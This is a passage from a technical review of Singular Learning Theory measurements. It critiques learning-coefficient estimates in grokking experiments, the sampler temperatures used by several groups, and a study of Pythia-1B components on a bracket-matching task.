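This order is the reverse of what is expected, since λ should fall when the network generalises. The comparison favours the memorising solution because freezing the input weights removes most of its parameters. Cullen and colleagues call their formula a generic reference value and note that K can be replaced by a smaller number if the trained network effectively uses fewer units. The replacement would have to be below 344 for the generalising value to fall below the memorising upper bound, and no more than 35 for it to fall below the memorising lower bound.

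In a test of the formula, λ̂ at the end of training grew linearly with p and with K. The number of parameters, 3pK, and the upper bound for memorising also grow linearly with both, so the result doesn't specifically support the formula for the generalising solution.

This experiment partly replicates the earlier work, confirming that λ̂ grows linearly with p and resembles the validation loss during training. But Panickssery and Vaintrob found that λ̂ was only slightly larger in wider networks, while Cullen and colleagues found that it grew in proportion to the number of hidden units. The two groups used different architectures and sampler settings, and it's unclear which difference caused the disagreement.

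Cullen and colleagues varied the learning rate and found that at higher rates the delay before generalisation was shorter and the peak of λ̂ was lower. They did not vary λ̂ itself, so a higher learning rate might shorten the delay and lower the peak through separate mechanisms. They measured the delay as the average gap between training and validation accuracy. They set this to zero if the network never reached 95% validation accuracy, so a run that fails to generalise gets the same score as one that generalises at once.

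### Predicting the waiting time

If memorising and generalising solutions have different free energies, the difference might help predict how long grokking takes. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested this idea with a formula inspired by the Arrhenius law of chemistry. In that law, molecules must cross an energy barrier to react, and the typical waiting time grows exponentially with the barrier's height divided by the temperature.

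Lakkapragada replaces the barrier with the difference in free energy between the memorising and generalising networks. With F_i for the memorising checkpoint, F_j for the generalising one and r for the number of training steps between them, the hypothesis is

r ∝ exp(β_eff (F_i − F_j)),

where β_eff is an effective inverse temperature that depends on settings such as the learning rate and batch size.

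Lakkapragada trained 500 networks to add modulo 53 on 40% of the possible sums, and 168 of them grokked. For these runs, a plot of log r against the free-energy difference had a negative slope and a low R² (the share of the variation that the fitted line explains). He considers this consistent with the hypothesis, but the direction of the result is hard to interpret. With a positive β_eff, the printed formula implies a positive slope. A negative slope would fit if the plotted difference were F_j − F_i, or if the exponent had the opposite sign. He also states that the printed difference is negative, which would mean that free energy rises when a network groks, yet he describes the transition as a decrease.

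A more basic problem with the hypothesis is that the waiting time in the Arrhenius law depends on the barrier, not on the difference in energy between the start and the end. Suppose that two systems start at an energy of 10 and end at 0, in units of the temperature. If the barrier peaks at 12 in one system and at 20 in the other, the second takes e⁸, or about 3,000, times as long to cross, although the drop is the same. The drop determines only how much more common forward crossings are than backward ones. Lakkapragada did not measure a barrier and lists a method for estimating one as future work.

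Leaving out the 332 runs that did not grok may also have changed the slope, since some might have grokked with longer training. Errors in λ̂ matter too, because they are multiplied by log n, which is about 7 for the roughly 1,124 training examples. An error of 10 in the difference between two estimates therefore changes the free-energy difference by about 70.

Lakkapragada repeated the test on 60 toy models of superposition, training each for 4,500 iterations. This time the slope was positive, but it became negative when he used a cruder method to detect jumps in the loss. He calls the experiment inconclusive, which seems right. Together, the two tests provide no reliable evidence that free-energy differences predict waiting times.

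### The temperatures behind these results

The transformer and grokking experiments used a much smaller inverse temperature β than the standard choice of 1/log n. This raises γ/(nβ), where γ is the strength of the pull towards the checkpoint. The estimate largely leaves out directions whose curvature is below this value.

| Experiment | nβ used | nβ at β = 1/log n | γ | Curvature below which directions contribute little |
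|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, Hoogland and colleagues | 22 | 72,000 | 100 or 200 | 5 to 9 |
| Regression model, Hoogland and colleagues | 67 | 76,000 | 67 | 1 |
| Modular addition, Cullen and colleagues | 30 | 160 | 5 | 0.2 |

The table gives a range for the language model because the paper reports two values of γ. The last figure in the table is too optimistic. With a step size of 10⁻⁴, the sampler needs about 4,000 steps to spread out along a flat direction, but Cullen and colleagues ran it for only 700, so directions with curvature up to about 0.8 did not contribute fully.

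Hoogland and colleagues chose the higher temperature because the standard choice forces the sampler to take smaller steps as n grows, so it needs larger batches and longer runs. The higher temperature also makes the estimate less sensitive to checkpoints that have not reached a minimum. By Cai's formula for a loss with a steady slope, a gradient of norm 0.01 would lower λ̂ by about 5,200 at the standard temperature with γ = 100, but by 0.0005 at the temperature used for the language model. This helps explain why the estimates were stable throughout training even though few checkpoints were near a minimum.

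At the temperatures used, λ̂ describes only the coarse shape of the loss. The stages therefore reflect the behaviour of the steep directions, and other boundaries might appear at a lower temperature. Hoogland and colleagues tried a grid of sampler settings on the final regression checkpoint and tested the chosen settings on some earlier checkpoints. Those tests help rule out sampling failures, but they do not show that the boundaries stay in the same place at other temperatures. Cullen and colleagues kept their settings fixed across runs and interpret the values of λ̂ only up to an unknown scale.

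One of Lakkapragada's other experiments shows how a weak direction can be mistaken for a singular one. He fitted polynomials of degree up to about 1,000 to data on intervals such as −0.5 to 0.5 and found that λ̂ was well below half the degree, especially on the narrowest interval. He suggests that restricting the inputs creates singularities by letting different coefficients give the same function, but a polynomial's values on any interval determine all its coefficients. A simpler explanation is that high powers hardly affect the output. Between −0.5 and 0.5, changing the coefficient of x²⁰ by 1 changes the output by at most a millionth. The model is regular if the inputs are spread over the interval, but λ̂ misses the weak directions. Similarly, a fall in λ̂ during training can mean that directions have become weaker without any becoming singular.

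He also repeated a check that Lau and colleagues made on linear networks. For maps of rank r from 100 inputs to 100 outputs, the exact λ is 100r − ½r². The fitted curve had the right shape, but its coefficients were 13–14% too small.

### A billion-parameter model at many temperatures

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) directly tests how much the temperature matters by measuring the same checkpoints at many temperatures. The checkpoints come from Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters whose developers released 154 checkpoints from its training. The paper measures each of the model's 144 components separately, which are 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs, the blocks between the attention layers that process each position on its own.

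Ji and colleagues needed a task whose important components they could identify without using λ̂, so they chose bracket matching, in which the model has to close the most recently opened bracket with one of the right type. The final model does this about 60% of the time. When it fails, it usually opens another bracket instead. The researchers found 26 components that carry out the task, and tested their account by removing the part of the internal signal that records which brackets are open. This reduced accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random parts of the same size left it between 58.4% and 62.6%.

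The experiments measured geometry by adding Gaussian noise to the weights of one component at a time. The radius r is the standard deviation of the noise, relative to the typical size of the weights. The experiments tested a panel of 33 components, including all 26 from the circuit, at eight radii from 0.00625 to 0.4 and 16 values of nβ from 100 to a million. For all 144 components, they sampled at r = 0.1 and computed the Fisher information, which gives the curvatures of the loss.

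Their loss measures how far the predictions move from those of the unperturbed checkpoint, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum and the slopes that can produce negative estimates disappear. But the loss no longer depends on whether the predictions are correct. It measures how easily a perturbation changes what the network already does, including its mistakes.

Ji and colleagues kept only samples that left the predictions nearly unchanged. At a radius of 0.025 almost all samples met this condition, but at 0.2 only about half of the component-checkpoint pairs had all their samples inside the allowed region. The usual sampler, SGLD, at its standard settings moved each weight by several times that weight's typical size and changed the predictions. When the pull toward the checkpoint was strong enough to prevent this, it determined where the samples fell, so they gave no information about the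 loss. This casts doubt on whether SGLD estimates for models of this size describe the neighbourhood of a checkpoint.

Inside the allowed region, the loss was almost exactly quadratic. At a radius of 0.025, the quadratic approximation differed from the average loss by a median of 0.04%. The added noise acts like a pull of strength γ = 1/r², so a direction with curvature μ contributes ½ · nβr²μ/(1 + nβr²μ) to λ̂. Ji and colleagues could sample reliably only at fairly high temperatures, where the samples stay close to the added noise, so they calculated the results for lower temperatures from the curvatures. They checked on the panel that corrections for the quartic part of the loss were small.

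When nβr² is below about 10, λ̂ is proportional to the sum of the curvatures. At larger values, it increasingly reflects the number of steep directions, with each sufficiently steep one contributing about ½. λ̂ grew roughly fourteenfold as nβr² rose from 10,000 to a million, whereas it should eventually level off if it were approaching a learning coefficient. It kept growing because the curvatures are spread over many sizes, with no gap between large and small ones. This matches Vaintrob's argument that trained networks have no natural cutoff.

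The sum of curvatures fell by a median factor of 9.4 over training, then rose again late in training. Most of this change was shared across the whole model. The median rank correlation between the curvature curves of two different components was 0.91, compared with 0.47 for the curves showing the effects of removing them. The late rise came mainly from changes in the signals the components receive, since changes in their own weights slightly lowered the curvature.

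Ji and colleagues then asked whether changes in geometry between neighbouring checkpoints went with changes in the effect of removing a component. They corrected for the overall loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The median rank correlations depend strongly on the temperature:

| Measure of geometry | 26 circuit components | 118 other components |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of curvatures (small nβr²) | 0.56 | 0.49 |
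| Count of steep directions (nβr² = 10⁶) | 0.09 | 0.47 |

The count barely follows the growth of the components that do the task because, as Ji and colleagues explain, these components become more important by strengthening their effect along directions that are already steep. If a curvature grows from 0.001 to 0.01, its contribution to λ̂ rises about ninefold at nβr² = 10, from 0.005 to 0.045, but stays at almost exactly ½ at nβr² = 10⁶. An experimenter who used only the lowest temperature would therefore conclude that λ̂ hardly follows the circuit, even though it does at a high temperature.

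Ji and colleagues found that a component's sum of curvatures had a median correlation of 0.51 with the effect of removing that component and 0.50 with the typical removal effect across the whole model. The sum therefore mostly shows when the model as a whole is changing, not which component is responsible. The count was more specific, with a correlation of 0.40 for a component's own removal effect and 0.13 for the typical one, but this specificity came from the components outside the circuit.

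A third measure, the curvature of the loss when a component's output is scaled slightly up or down, did much better. Its changes had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the removal effect. That is close to what one should expect, because removing a component means scaling its output to zero. The result shows that the effect of slight scaling predicts the effect of full removal. It gives little support to λ̂, because the sum of curvatures had almost no remaining correlation with the removal effect after controlling for this measure.

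The SGLD estimate from samples that left the allowed region did follow one aspect of learning, the model's development of an internal record of how far back the last unclosed bracket is. The correlation was 0.46, while none of the local measures followed this record. Part of the estimate reflects non-quadratic growth in the loss, but that part was mostly a trend shared by the whole model and did not identify the components responsible.

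Measuring geometry one component at a time also fails to detect components that can replace each other. For example, removing all eight attention heads in the first layer does far more damage than the separate removals would suggest. Changes in the heads' summed curvatures correlated at 0.71 with changes in the summed effects of single removals, but at only 0.03 with changes in the effect of removing all eight. Measuring pairs of components worked somewhat better. An interaction measure that goes beyond the ordinary curvatures correlated at 0.14 to 0.16 with the extra effect of removing both members of a circuit pair, compared with 0.05 for control pairs.

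A second set of bracket strings gave nearly the same curves, so the measurements are repeatable, but they come from one training run and one artificial task. At the final checkpoint, the ranking of all 144 components by λ̂ had a correlation of 0.64 with their ranking by removal effect. The correlation was only 0.16 for brackets in natural text, where Ji and colleagues had not identified a circuit.

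The interventions in this study show which components matter, but the link to geometry is still a correlation. Ji and colleagues compared changes in geometry with changes in removal effects over the same intervals, so the results do not show which came first.
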